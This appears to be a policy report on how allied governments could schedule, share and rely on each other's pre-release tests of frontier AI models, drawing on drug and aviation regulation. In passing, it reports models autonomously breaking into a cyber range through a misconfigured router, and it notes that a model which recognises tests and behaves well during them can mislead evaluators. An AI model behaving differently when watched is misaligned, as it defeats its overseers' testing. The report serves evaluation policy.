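A staged release gives allies that test later more time. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to selected partners and planned to continue testing during that preview, before the wider release. An ally that could not test the model before the preview could still have done useful work during it. Testing during a preview would help less with a hacking model, because some of the danger begins when the first partners receive it.

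### The strain on the developer

Parallel testing creates more work for the developer's staff at any one time. Each outside team needs accounts, suitable versions of the model, security arrangements and someone to answer its questions. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may have few people experienced in this work, and that those people may be too busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the testers and using common standards, so that the company need not negotiate new terms with each team.

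Computing power can run short too. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. That figure covers only the computing used to run the model under attack. A government team would presumably need far less, but in the same weeks that the developer is running its own final tests.

Testing in turn spreads this work out without reducing it. In the example with three governments, the developer supports 65 days of testing under either schedule, but a coordinator would be on duty for 71 days if the governments test in turn and 30 if they test at the same time. Large developers seem able to support several outside teams. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported tests by UK AISI, SecureBio, the security companies Irregular and Gray Swan, and four private red-teaming organisations. They may not all have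 worked in the same weeks, but a company that can manage this many testers for one launch can probably support a second government. A small developer might not be able to, and would have a better reason to ask governments to take turns.

### Four schedules compared

Suppose again that a developer has a model ready on 1 June and plans to release it on 1 July, and that governments A and B each want three weeks to test it. The table shows what happens under four schedules.

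| Schedule | Government A | Government B | Days left before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive first period of 30 days | 1–21 June | no test before release | 9 |
| Fixed lag of 7 days | 1–21 June | 8–28 June | 2 |
| Simultaneous start | 1–21 June | 1–21 June | 9 |
| Simultaneous start with a shared recheck | 1–21 June and 26–28 June | 1–21 June and 26–28 June | 2 |

An exclusive first period makes most sense for a model that is strong at hacking, while the first government is getting the worst flaws repaired. It also suits a test that only one government can run, for example in a classified facility. Allies lose least if the developer is willing to postpone the release. The period should end when the first government has finished. If A gave up its exclusive access on 21 June, B could start after a three-day handover and have six days to test.

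With a fixed lag, B starts on a set date whether or not A has finished. A gets time for urgent repairs, and the developer can set up one team before the other. The longest workable lag is W − d − r, where W is the number of days available, d is the length of B's test and r is the number of days the developer needs for repairs afterwards. With 30 days available, a 21-day test and five days for repairs, the lag can be no more than four days. For Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 11 days after UK AISI began, an eight-day test would have allowed a lag of at most three days, with no time left for repairs.

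A one-week lag therefore does little harm only if the developer has the model ready well over a month before release. The ally must also get access on the planned date. A government that finds something alarming in its first week will want to extend its head start, just when its ally most needs to see the model.

A simultaneous start is the best choice when time is short, because it is the only one of the four schedules that gives both governments their full three weeks and leaves the developer nine days to respond. If the developer supplies the same snapshot to both governments, it also produces two independent sets of results on the same version. It works best when both teams have their tests ready and the developer has enough staff and computing power. But nobody outside the company checks the repairs or the final version.

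A shared recheck addresses that weakness but uses most of the spare time. In the example, the developer makes repairs from 22 to 25 June. Both governments then spend three days repeating a few quick tests on the final version and attacking the repaired safeguards in new ways. UK AISI did something similar with Opus 4.6, confirming that its findings seemed to hold for the final model. Anthropic does not say how much extra testing this took.

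The recheck is most useful when the model is still changing or when the tests concern its safeguards, which developers tend to alter in response to findings. It is of little use if the developer keeps changing the model afterwards, so the developer has to agree to make no changes during the last few days. If the model is already finished, the governments would do better to spend those days on the main tests.

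For a general-purpose model that is still in training, having both governments start at the same time and recheck later looks like the best of the four options. For a model with exceptional hacking ability, having the ally join a few days later would give the first government time to begin urgent repairs. Even a short testing period has room for a recheck if the main tests are shorter. In the 11 days available for Opus 4.5, two governments could have tested together for seven days, left Anthropic two days for repairs and used the last two to check the result.

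## What repeated tests cost and what they add

When two governments test the same model in the same week, the second team will repeat some of the first team's work. Whether the repetition is worthwhile depends on what it costs, who pays for it, and how likely the second team is to find something the first missed.

A government that tests a model has to build the test, run it, and pay specialists to prepare it and interpret the results. The developer has to support the testers, and it loses revenue if they delay the release. A second government that reuses a finished test avoids most of the building cost, and testing in parallel can avoid the delay.

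### Zero Energy

Building a test and running it can take very different amounts of resources, as UK AISI's hardest hacking test shows. The test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute needed five months to design, build and secure it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design.

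The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login details for it. It succeeds if it recovers the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. UK AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

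| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Constantin reports that the institute ran its GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November, days before the model's launch. The institute therefore had access to an unreleased OpenAI model a month after the White House's reported reversal. Twelve runs of this length would take more than four days if done one after another, so the institute must have run several at once.

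The range was easier than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. No security staff were watching, and the institute had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The models' cyber safeguards were also off. The results show that both Astra models can get through a fairly well-defended network on their own, but not that they could do so against an alert defender.

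### Sharing the range instead of rationing the runs

At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. Building the range would have cost about $312,500, the price of 1,860 runs, on the rough assumption that five people worked on it full time for five months at $150,000 a year each, including overheads.

Let B be the cost of building a range, R the cost of one government's runs on it, and k the number of governments. If each government builds its own range, they spend k(B + R) in total. If they share one, they spend B + kR. On the figures above, three governments would spend about $943,500 with separate ranges and $318,500 with a shared one, a saving of $625,000. If only one of the three ran the test, they would save another $4,000.

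The $168 estimate covers only model usage, not staff or the computers that host the network. Such estimates can also be far off. For software engineering agents, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that published running costs differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. But even if a run actually cost 12 times the published figure, excluding two governments would save less than $50,000. Governments that want to save money on tests like this one should share the range and let every partner run it.

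Sharing is already partly practical. Outside researchers use UK AISI's Inspect software, for example in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares AI agents at attacking and defending computer systems. An ally could also buy a cyber range. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom scenarios, and hosting for many ranges at once.

The two Astra models solved the Zero Energy range the first time UK AISI used it, although the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. A test with such a short useful life is better shared early than kept private until every new model can pass it. This holds despite the main argument against sharing, which is that each extra user makes the test more likely to leak into a developer's training data.

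Some automated tests cost more to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, found that its cheapest benchmark averaged $13 per evaluation. Its researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on another benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the project's benchmarks at roughly $800. A small institute might have to choose among the expensive tests, but these sums would be small for a body with UK AISI's £66 million a year.

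### Studies with human participants

Biology is different because the question is often whether a model helps a person do laboratory work, which can only be tested with people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

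Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models may still have helped a little. People who had them got further on most steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Because so few people finished the core sequence, the results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely as the others to finish it.

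The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to one of the researchers who ran it, writing for METR (2026). That cost falls between his figures for two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But rerunning a benchmark on the next model costs very little, whereas a second trial needs new participants, more laboratory time and another eight weeks.

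Most of the cost of a single trial is fixed, and he considers it easy to add another model once the participants are there. This is true if the new model joins the list that participants may use, as in this trial. To learn which model helped, the organisers would need a separate group for each model, and so more participants.

If three governments each ran such a trial, they would spend $5.7 million and get three imprecise answers, perhaps about three different sets of models. For the same money they could run one trial with at least three times as many participants, because they would pay the fixed costs once. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many participants, which is another reason to combine budgets. For human studies, one joint trial is better value than several national ones, unless a second trial would answer a different question, such as whether models help trained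 biologists.

### Expert time, developer support and delay

Specialists' time is often a larger cost than computing. When the AI Security Institute used AI models to look for weaknesses in one of its own computing environments, it spent less than £1,000 in total on tokens (the units of text by which developers charge). But it needed the judgement of its most experienced engineers to pick out the important reports, and the method that had looked easiest to set up used the most human time.

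A second government has to pay for this work again even if it borrows the test, and it may not find the right people. The researcher writing for METR thinks a lack of talent is a bigger obstacle to running more biology trials than a lack of money. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI more money and to create a foundation that would, among other things, help train and recruit staff.

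The developer's costs are harder to estimate. If it gives a government free access, 12 runs on Zero Energy cost it about $2,000 in computing, based on the published estimate. Its engineers' time is probably worth more, particularly in the last weeks before a launch.

Delay can be the largest cost. If a new model earned $1 million a day more than the one it replaced (an invented figure), a week's delay would cost the developer $7 million, more than three times the price of the biology trial. A developer might therefore be happy to support two teams testing at once but object to them testing one after the other.

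### How much a second tester adds

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of two testers finds it with probability p. If their results are unrelated, both miss it with probability (1 − p)². But testers often use similar methods and miss the same things. Let ρ be the correlation between their results. It is 0 if one tester's result tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always find the danger together or miss it together. The probability that both miss it is then

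(1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p).

The second term is the covariance of the two results, which measures how far they move together. Subtracting the expression from 1 and rearranging gives the probability that at least one tester finds the danger:

p + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p).

The first p is what one tester achieves alone, and the rest is what the second adds.

| Chance that one tester finds the danger | Both, ρ = 0 | Both, ρ = 0.5 | Both, ρ = 1 |
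|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 40.5% | 30% |
| 60% | 84% | 72% | 60% |
| 90% | 99% | 94.5% | 90% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured p or ρ for government tests. But they show that a second tester adds most when the first is about as likely to miss the danger as to find it. When almost any competent team would get a test right, a second team adds little, however independent it is.

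A newer, less capable institute with its own methods can be as useful as a second expert team that works much like the first. If one tester finds the danger 60% of the time, another finds it 30% of the time, and their results are independent, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, so together they find it 72% of the time. Two testers who each find it 60% of the time also reach 72% together when their results are correlated at ρ = 0.5.

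Shared questions, software and suppliers all raise ρ. If three governments had used Zero Energy with the same faulty router, all three would have given the models the same unintended help. Sharing a range therefore brings savings but raises ρ, and governments can limit the increase by changing the range's configuration or adding a test of their own. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them also raises ρ, because it can mislead teams that have nothing else in common. Different methods, languages and expert knowledge lower ρ, and so does withholding the first team's findings from the second team until the second has finished its main tests.

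Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat danger as a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. They define a function r(y), which measures how sensitive a set of tests is at each level of danger y. If the model's true level is y*, the probability that the tests put it no higher than some lower level ŷ is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y*.

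If two independent testers take the higher of their two estimates, their probabilities of underestimating the model multiply, so their sensitivities add. A second tester helps wherever its own sensitivity, r, is above zero. If neither has tests for the most severe dangers, their combined sensitivity to those dangers is zero, and both will underestimate the model.

### When a repeat is informative

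A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure does not show that it can't. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports UK AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A second team could usefully have tried those. Another 12 identical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would add little. Twelve successes in 12 runs already make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, by the usual 95% standard. Another 12 successes would raise that bound to about 88%, which would hardly change anyone's view of the danger. Repairing the router and running the test again might change that view.

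Token limits are one of the best-documented reasons for testers to get different results. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes work in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave models much higher limits than usual. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If that model's success rate also rose by the same amount with each doubling, a government with a limit of 10 million would report about 17%.

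The token limit also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased UK AISI's estimate of the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to 14, The Decoder reports. The horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the lower limit and every 40 to 50 days at the higher one. Two governments using different limits could therefore test the same models competently and still give their ministers very different warnings.

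Even a limit of 50 million tokens would have been too low for Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million, so at least six of its 12 successes would have been recorded as failures. A second government would have learned something important just by raising the limit. At the median run's price of about $2.30 per million tokens, the 23.1 million tokens above the limit cost only about $53.

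UK AISI notes that METR's results suggest larger token budgets may not help with all software engineering tasks. To find where more tokens stop being worthwhile, testers can divide the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already failed. Testers can also record success at every budget up to their limit, as *Beyond Success Rate* does. Another government could then look up the result for its preferred limit without repeating the test.

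Scores also depend on the software around the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that the choice of scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work, drastically changed both accuracy and cost. In the international network's first exercise, the same model scored differently depending on how it was prompted and graded. A repeat test that varies only one of these things can show how much a result depends on it. The second team should first rerun a small sample of the first team's test exactly, because if it changes everything at once and the scores differ, nobody will know why.

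The results for GPT-6 Astra show what a different kind of test can add. In UK AISI's range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and Astra always did, which looks like a sudden leap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a more gradual improvement. On a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, up from 14% for Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". An official would understand the model better with both sets of results. The range results alone might suggest that no target was safe, and Irregular's alone might suggest that the hardest targets were still out of reach.

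### Dividing the work by domain

Governments could avoid most duplication by giving each country a different subject, much as CAISI and UK AISI did with OpenAI's systems in 2025. Two governments that each cover both biology and cyber operations need four sets of tests between them, but only two if each takes one subject. Each government can then concentrate its specialists on its own subject, and the developer answers each set of technical questions only once.

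The weakness of dividing subjects between governments is that nobody checks the team responsible for each one. Suppose that each government working alone finds a danger 60% of the time, and that doubling its effort on one subject raises this to 70%. The gain is modest because the same people using the same methods tend to repeat their mistakes. If both governments cover both subjects, they find each danger 84% of the time when the correlation between their results (ρ) is 0, and 72% when it is 0.5, compared with 70% if they divide the work. On these assumptions, dividing the work finds more dangers only if ρ is above about 0.58, though it may still be worth choosing for the savings.

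In biology, question-based tests and laboratory trials can reveal each other's blind spots, but only if both are used. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A government responsible for biology that relied only on such questions might have concluded that AI now enabled novices to do advanced laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many novices finished such work with and without AI. However, their trial did not test whether models help experts, and 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

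Dividing the work may also leave some subjects untested. CAISI concentrates on national security, so if each government tested only the subjects it cared about most, perhaps none would test how models influence people's views. When one country's tests use secret knowledge about weapons, its partners also cannot easily judge how thorough those tests are.

If one government led testing on each subject and a second ran a small independent check, they would avoid much of this risk. Suppose the lead finds a danger 70% of the time and the check, using different methods, finds it 30% of the time. If their results are unrelated, together they find it 79% of the time. For cyber operations, the check might be a few runs on a different cyber range. For biology, it might be a new set of questions, while the lead runs any human trial or the two governments pay for it jointly.

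### Objections to repeated requests

Developers have seldom complained in public about several governments asking for the same tests. In June 2026, OpenAI objected to government control over who could use a model, not to repeated tests. But companies on tight release schedules have obvious reasons to dislike duplication. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the biology trial. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists avoiding redundant work among the benefits of companies sharing safety techniques.

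The researcher writing for METR accepts that a human trial for every release is not feasible. He proposes testing several models together in one trial about every six months, and using the results to check whether the quicker benchmarks are reliable. If a trial revealed a problem, the developer would tighten its safeguards. He acknowledges that this does not work for models whose weights are published, or if the danger between trials would be too great.

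For automated tests, the testers' better reply is that running the same model again costs little and different methods find different things. The companies seem to accept the second point. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models, although each developer had already tested its own. A company has a stronger complaint when two governments ask its engineers the same questions about setting up access, or when a second team repeats a test whose result was already clear. Governments could address that complaint by sending one joint list of technical questions and explaining what the second team will do differently in each repeated test.

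## Relying on another government's tests

A government that gets no early access to a model, or too little time with it, may still be able to use another government's test results. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and aircraft already use their foreign counterparts' work. Their experience shows what a government needs to know before it can safely skip its own tests.

### From reading a report to accepting its result

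The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, defines reliance in its *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for one's own decision. A regulator can do this through an abridged review, checking only part of the evidence itself. Under recognition, it accepts the other authority's decision with little or no review.

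Suppose government A has tested a model's hacking ability and government B has not. The table shows how B could use A's work.

| Step | What B does | What B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Runs all its own tests, using A's report to plan them | A clear account of A's methods and findings |
| Abridged review | Accepts some results and tests only the gaps | The same model version, comparable methods, and enough raw data to check a sample |
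| Recognition | Accepts A's conclusion without testing | Common standards, and evidence that A is competent and independent |

Comparable methods matter because A may not have tested everything that B cares about. In one of IMDRF's examples, a regulator decides to rely on a foreign regulator only for higher-risk devices, because the foreign regulator exempts low-risk devices from registration and doesn't assess them. Similarly, B could use CAISI's cyber results but would have nothing to rely on for a subject CAISI had not tested.

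Raw data lets a government that relies on another's tests catch mistakes in them. In the 2024 network exercise, the teams compared output logs and found a mistake in Singapore's first mathematics score. A government that had received only that score would have relied on a wrong number.

When government B recognizes government A's test results, it sees little of the evidence in any particular case, so it has to judge beforehand whether A is competent and independent. An ally might ask about the independence of both main AI institutes, because CAISI's work is partly meant to promote American AI abroad and UK AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. B also needs the right to run its own test if a result looks wrong.

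### How Project Orbis works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Orbis with the Australian and Canadian regulators in May 2019 so that several countries could review the same cancer drug at about the same time. Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have since joined, according to FDA's *Project Orbis*.

The FDA's reviewers or the drug company can propose an application, and each partner decides whether to take part. The FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the company signs a separate letter for each country, authorising the regulators to share information about that application. The company chooses which regulators to apply to. The regulators hold regular calls, and the FDA shares its data analysis. Agencies normally show each other their questions before sending them to the company, so that it does not get several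 versions of the same question.

Each agency still reviews the drug itself and makes its own decision on its own timetable. The FDA can approve a drug while the company is still answering another regulator's questions. In the first Orbis review, Canada approved the treatment for a slightly different use than the United States and Australia did.

How closely the agencies work together depends on when the company applies. Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, distinguish three types. In type A, the company applies to the FDA and the partner at about the same time. In type B, the partner gets the application more than 30 days after the FDA, and in type C it typically gets it after the FDA has approved the drug. Partners attend the FDA's review meetings under types A and B but not under type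 C. Type C is the most common, so much of Orbis is closer to reading a finished report than to parallel review.

### What Orbis changed

By early September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 cancer drugs through Orbis, and at least one partner had approved 88 of them. The table, based on figures from Skerritt and colleagues, compares Orbis drugs with other cancer drugs. The submission gap is the time between the company's application to the FDA and its application to the partner.

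| Regulator | Change in submission gap (days) | Change in review time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | −395 | +23 |
| Switzerland | −233 | −120 |
| Canada | −165 | −77 |
| Brazil | −90 | +50 |
| Israel | −75 | +2 |
| Singapore | −39 | −94 |

Except in Singapore, most of the time saved came from companies applying sooner. Three regulators took longer to review Orbis drugs than other cancer drugs. Despite the extra work of coordinating the project, the FDA approved Orbis drugs in 215 days, compared with 240 for the others.

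*Project Orbis* (2024), by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, compares 31 Orbis applications from 2020 and 2021 with 41 others. The median submission gap was 33 days for Orbis applications and 168 days for the others, and the median review time was 235.5 days for Orbis applications and 314 days for the others. These differences are smaller than those in the table, probably because the two comparisons cover different years and applications.

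Neither comparison is a fair test of the programme. Orbis is mainly for promising drugs that qualify for the FDA's faster priority review, and companies and regulators might have moved quickly on those drugs anyway. Swissmedic was also assessing its own work, and two of the three researchers behind the wider review work at Eli Lilly, a drug company that gains from quicker approvals. Orbis probably did shorten the submission gaps, though, because it is set up to arrange early applications.

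For AI, this suggests that allies would gain more from getting a model at the same time as the Americans than from getting an American report about it sooner. Orbis also shows that the FDA can share a review without waiting for its partners or giving up its own decision. But the FDA risks little by letting the Swiss read a file on a cancer drug, while early access to a model that can break into networks carries a greater risk.

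Swissmedic also found that, for new active substances, it reached the same decision as the FDA on 88% of Orbis applications and 82% of others. It concludes that Orbis made decisions more consistent, but there were at most 31 Orbis applications, so the six-point difference amounts to no more than about two decisions. It is more useful to know that even under Orbis, two experienced regulators looking at the same drug disagreed about one time in eight.

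Drug regulators rarely give full recognition to foreign decisions. Among the larger regulators outside the United States and the EU, Skerritt and colleagues found it only in Mexico, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. The fastest British route takes 60 days but excludes the first drug of a new class and drugs that have only conditional approval elsewhere. Regulators are thus least willing to accept a foreign decision when the product is new and the evidence is incomplete, which is the case for almost every frontier AI model.

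### Accepting each other's factory inspections

The United States and the EU have gone further with routine inspections of drug factories. Each normally uses the other's inspection reports instead of sending its own inspectors. Before this, both sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year even if it had a good record, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023).

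The two sides signed a first version of the agreement in 1998 but never fully carried it out. In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its internal audits, which assess national regulators against 78 indicators. The FDA watched the regulators inspect factories, then examined their conflict-of-interest rules, training records and samples of their reports. It recognised the first countries in November 2017 and the last, Slovakia, in July 2019, almost five years after the EU's invitation and 21 years after the original agreement.

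The FDA looks for a partner with legal authority to inspect, enough money, trained inspectors, and the power to act against a dangerous factory. The partner's procedures do not have to be identical to the FDA's. The FDA can also recognise a regulator for some products only. Malta's recognition, for example, excludes sterile drugs, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

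Both sides may still inspect any factory at any time, and each decides for itself how to respond to a bad report. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) adds that since October 2025 European regulators have also been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States, case by case. Human vaccines remain outside the scheme. Before approving a new drug, the FDA decides separately whether to inspect the factory itself.

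The agreement recognises the inspectors, so the two sides do not have to negotiate again for each factory. AI testers would need similar recognition, because some developers now replace their best models after about 70 days. That is too little time for governments to agree on whether to trust each set of results, but they could assess an institute once and then check periodically that its work was still good.

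### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had relied on one another for years before two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU's regulator, EASA, validated American aircraft without repeating all the work of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament this arrangement had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in FAA-approved projects.

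EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes what the agency examined before it approved the aircraft in March 2017. EASA concentrated on differences between European and American rules and on new features that others had pointed out, such as the engines and cockpit displays. Nobody had made it clear enough to EASA that MCAS, a flight control function that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, was new or critical. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

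After the first crash, EASA adopted the FAA's emergency instructions the same day. After the second, it grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did and began its own review. Its pilots flew the aircraft and tested failures in simulators, and its staff audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer. EASA reviewed the whole flight control system, not just MCAS, and found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the stabiliser, the surface that helps hold the nose level, without a command. Boeing had to separate the wires. EASA also banned the aircraft from some high-precision navigation procedures because its simulator tests did not fully show that they were safe.

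This took about 20 experts some 20 months, according to EASA (2020). World of Aviation reports that Canada's regulator spent about 15,000 hours on its review and worked in parallel with the FAA for much of that time. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020. Canada issued its conditions two months later, together with an order on extra crew training (Transport Canada, *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements*, 2021), and EASA followed nine days later. Independent review therefore took a lot of staff time, but it added only about ten weeks in Europe after the American decision because the regulators worked at the same time.

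According to AIN, Ky said that EASA had tested the aircraft itself, in the air and in simulators, instead of leaving this to other authorities. That was nearly true, but for one type of failure EASA used other authorities' tests as part of its evidence, because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator.

Repeating every test would not guarantee finding every fault. In its original validation, EASA paid particular attention to the wiring rules and to how crews deal with unreliable airspeed readings, but its later review found serious weaknesses in both. Reliance did narrow EASA's choice of what to examine, since it had little reason to investigate a function that nobody had told it was important.

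An ally that had only an American report on an AI model would be in a similar position. It could question the results it was shown, but it might never learn of an ability that neither the developer nor the American testers had thought worth mentioning. Even a few days of access to the model would let the ally look for such abilities itself.

Canada continued to rely on the FAA's work after the crashes. Robinson, a Transport Canada official, complained that information about the aircraft "was not forthcoming" and said this had to change. He expected Canada to take a greater part in overseeing aircraft, but wanted to keep a system that saves other regulators from repeating the FAA's work.

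### How far the comparison carries

Drug and aircraft regulators can rely on each other partly because each can still block a product itself. A company that withholds data from Swissmedic cannot sell its drug in Switzerland, and EASA could ground an American aircraft without US consent. UK AISI has no such power. If it doubted an American result, it could test the model again only if the developer agreed, and in September 2026 the White House was asking developers not to agree. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but probably not quickly enough to check a result before release.

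The products differ too. Singapore and Brazil offer an abridged review only if the device is essentially the same as the one the foreign regulator approved. An AI model may change shortly before launch, so B could rely on A's result only if it knew how the version A tested differed from the final one.

AI testers also lack settled standards like the 78 indicators for factory inspections. A model's score can change greatly with the number of tokens the tester lets it use or the software around it. The American and Swiss drug regulators disagree about one new drug in eight even after decades of shared practice, so AI institutes should expect to disagree more often.

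Even if governments agreed on testing methods, they would not have the kind of decision that one drug regulator can recognise from another. FDA approval means that a company may sell a drug for a stated use. UK AISI measures what a model can do and has said that it does not certify models as safe. Another government can rely on those measurements, but it must decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

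AI testers, however, have less need to rely on each other's reviews than drug regulators do. A drug review takes most of a year, while the two institutes often test a model in about a week, and repeating an automated test can cost only a few thousand dollars. If B waits for A's report, it could use up all the time it had to run its own test. Reliance makes more sense for slow and expensive work, such as laboratory trials with human participants, and for governments without a team able to test a frontier model.

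### Moves towards recognising AI evaluations

No published agreement appears to commit one government to accept another's AI evaluations. The known agreements of 2025 and 2026 cover access, shared findings and joint testing. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to test a model, but they would be working for the Commission, which is different from accepting a foreign government's result.

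The international network of safety institutes has concentrated on common methods, most recently in its best-practice document. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) calls this kind of voluntary alignment "convergence" and says it does not oblige any authority to accept another's decisions. Convergence would still make reliance easier, because one government could more easily tell whether another had run a test in an acceptable way.

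Medical device regulators offer a model for using private testers as well. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, authorities from several countries jointly approve auditing organisations and reassess them every year. One audit of a manufacturer can then meet the requirements of all the participating authorities. The regulators piloted the program from 2014 to 2016 before adopting it. AI institutes could try the same with organisations such as METR or SecureBio, which already test models before release, but the institutes would first have to agree on what an adequate test includes.

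Two institutes could begin with a single type of test, such as a cyber range with a fixed token limit. Both would run it on a public model, exchange logs and compare results. An institute that did this well could then test unreleased models for both governments in that area, much as the FDA recognises Malta for some drugs but not others. The partner would need the right to rerun a sample of the tests. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a developer to allow this, so they would have to secure the right in their access agreements before the model was ready.

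## Passing test findings between governments

A government can rely on an ally's test only if the ally is free to share the results. Contracts with developers or intelligence agencies' secrecy rules often prevent this. Some findings are also so dangerous that sharing them, even with allies, could do more harm than good.

### From the tester to the public

If CAISI discovers that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a well-defended network, it tells the developer first, since only the developer can change the model. But if the test questions draw on classified intelligence, CAISI may be able to give the company only its conclusion, or to explain the details only to employees with security clearances.

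The developer can then tell other governments itself, unless the US government has classified the finding. But the developer may prefer not to, because a full account of the problem could reveal trade secrets about how its safeguards work. It may also have promised not to discuss the test.

CAISI could also tell UK AISI directly, if its agreement with the developer allows this. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, so an official who is unsure what the agreement permits has a personal reason to say nothing. Under the White House order, the government's access to covered frontier models is subject to nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms. These terms presumably exist to protect the developer, so a company that wanted allies to know about a problem could ask for wording that lets American agencies tell them.

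Classified findings follow different rules. American agencies can mark a document as closed to all foreign governments or list the allies that may see it. An ally that receives it must not pass it on without the consent of the agency that produced it. This rule, known as originator control or the third-party rule, makes agencies more willing to share, because the NSA can brief Britain without worrying that the material will reach 20 other governments. But it also means that Japan or Germany cannot get an American finding from Britain unless the United States agrees.

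If UK AISI makes the same finding in its own tests, it does not need American consent to share it. Only British secrecy rules and the institute's contract with the developer limit what it can do with the result. An ally with its own access to a model can therefore share its own findings with others.

The public usually learns of test findings last, if at all. A tester may withhold a finding because attackers could use it, as UK AISI did with its biology results in both of its 2024 reports with the US.

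### The sharing terms of the US–UK memorandum

The memorandum that the United States and Britain signed on 1 April 2024 covers sharing in a single line. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' institutes intended to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". They also intended to develop a common approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. They soon went further and tested two unreleased models together.

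The line on sharing states an intention but gives neither institute a right to the other's findings. It sets no deadline and doesn't list which findings a partner should expect. Its reference to contracts also lets each developer, in effect, block sharing, since a company can require in its agreement that results stay in the country.

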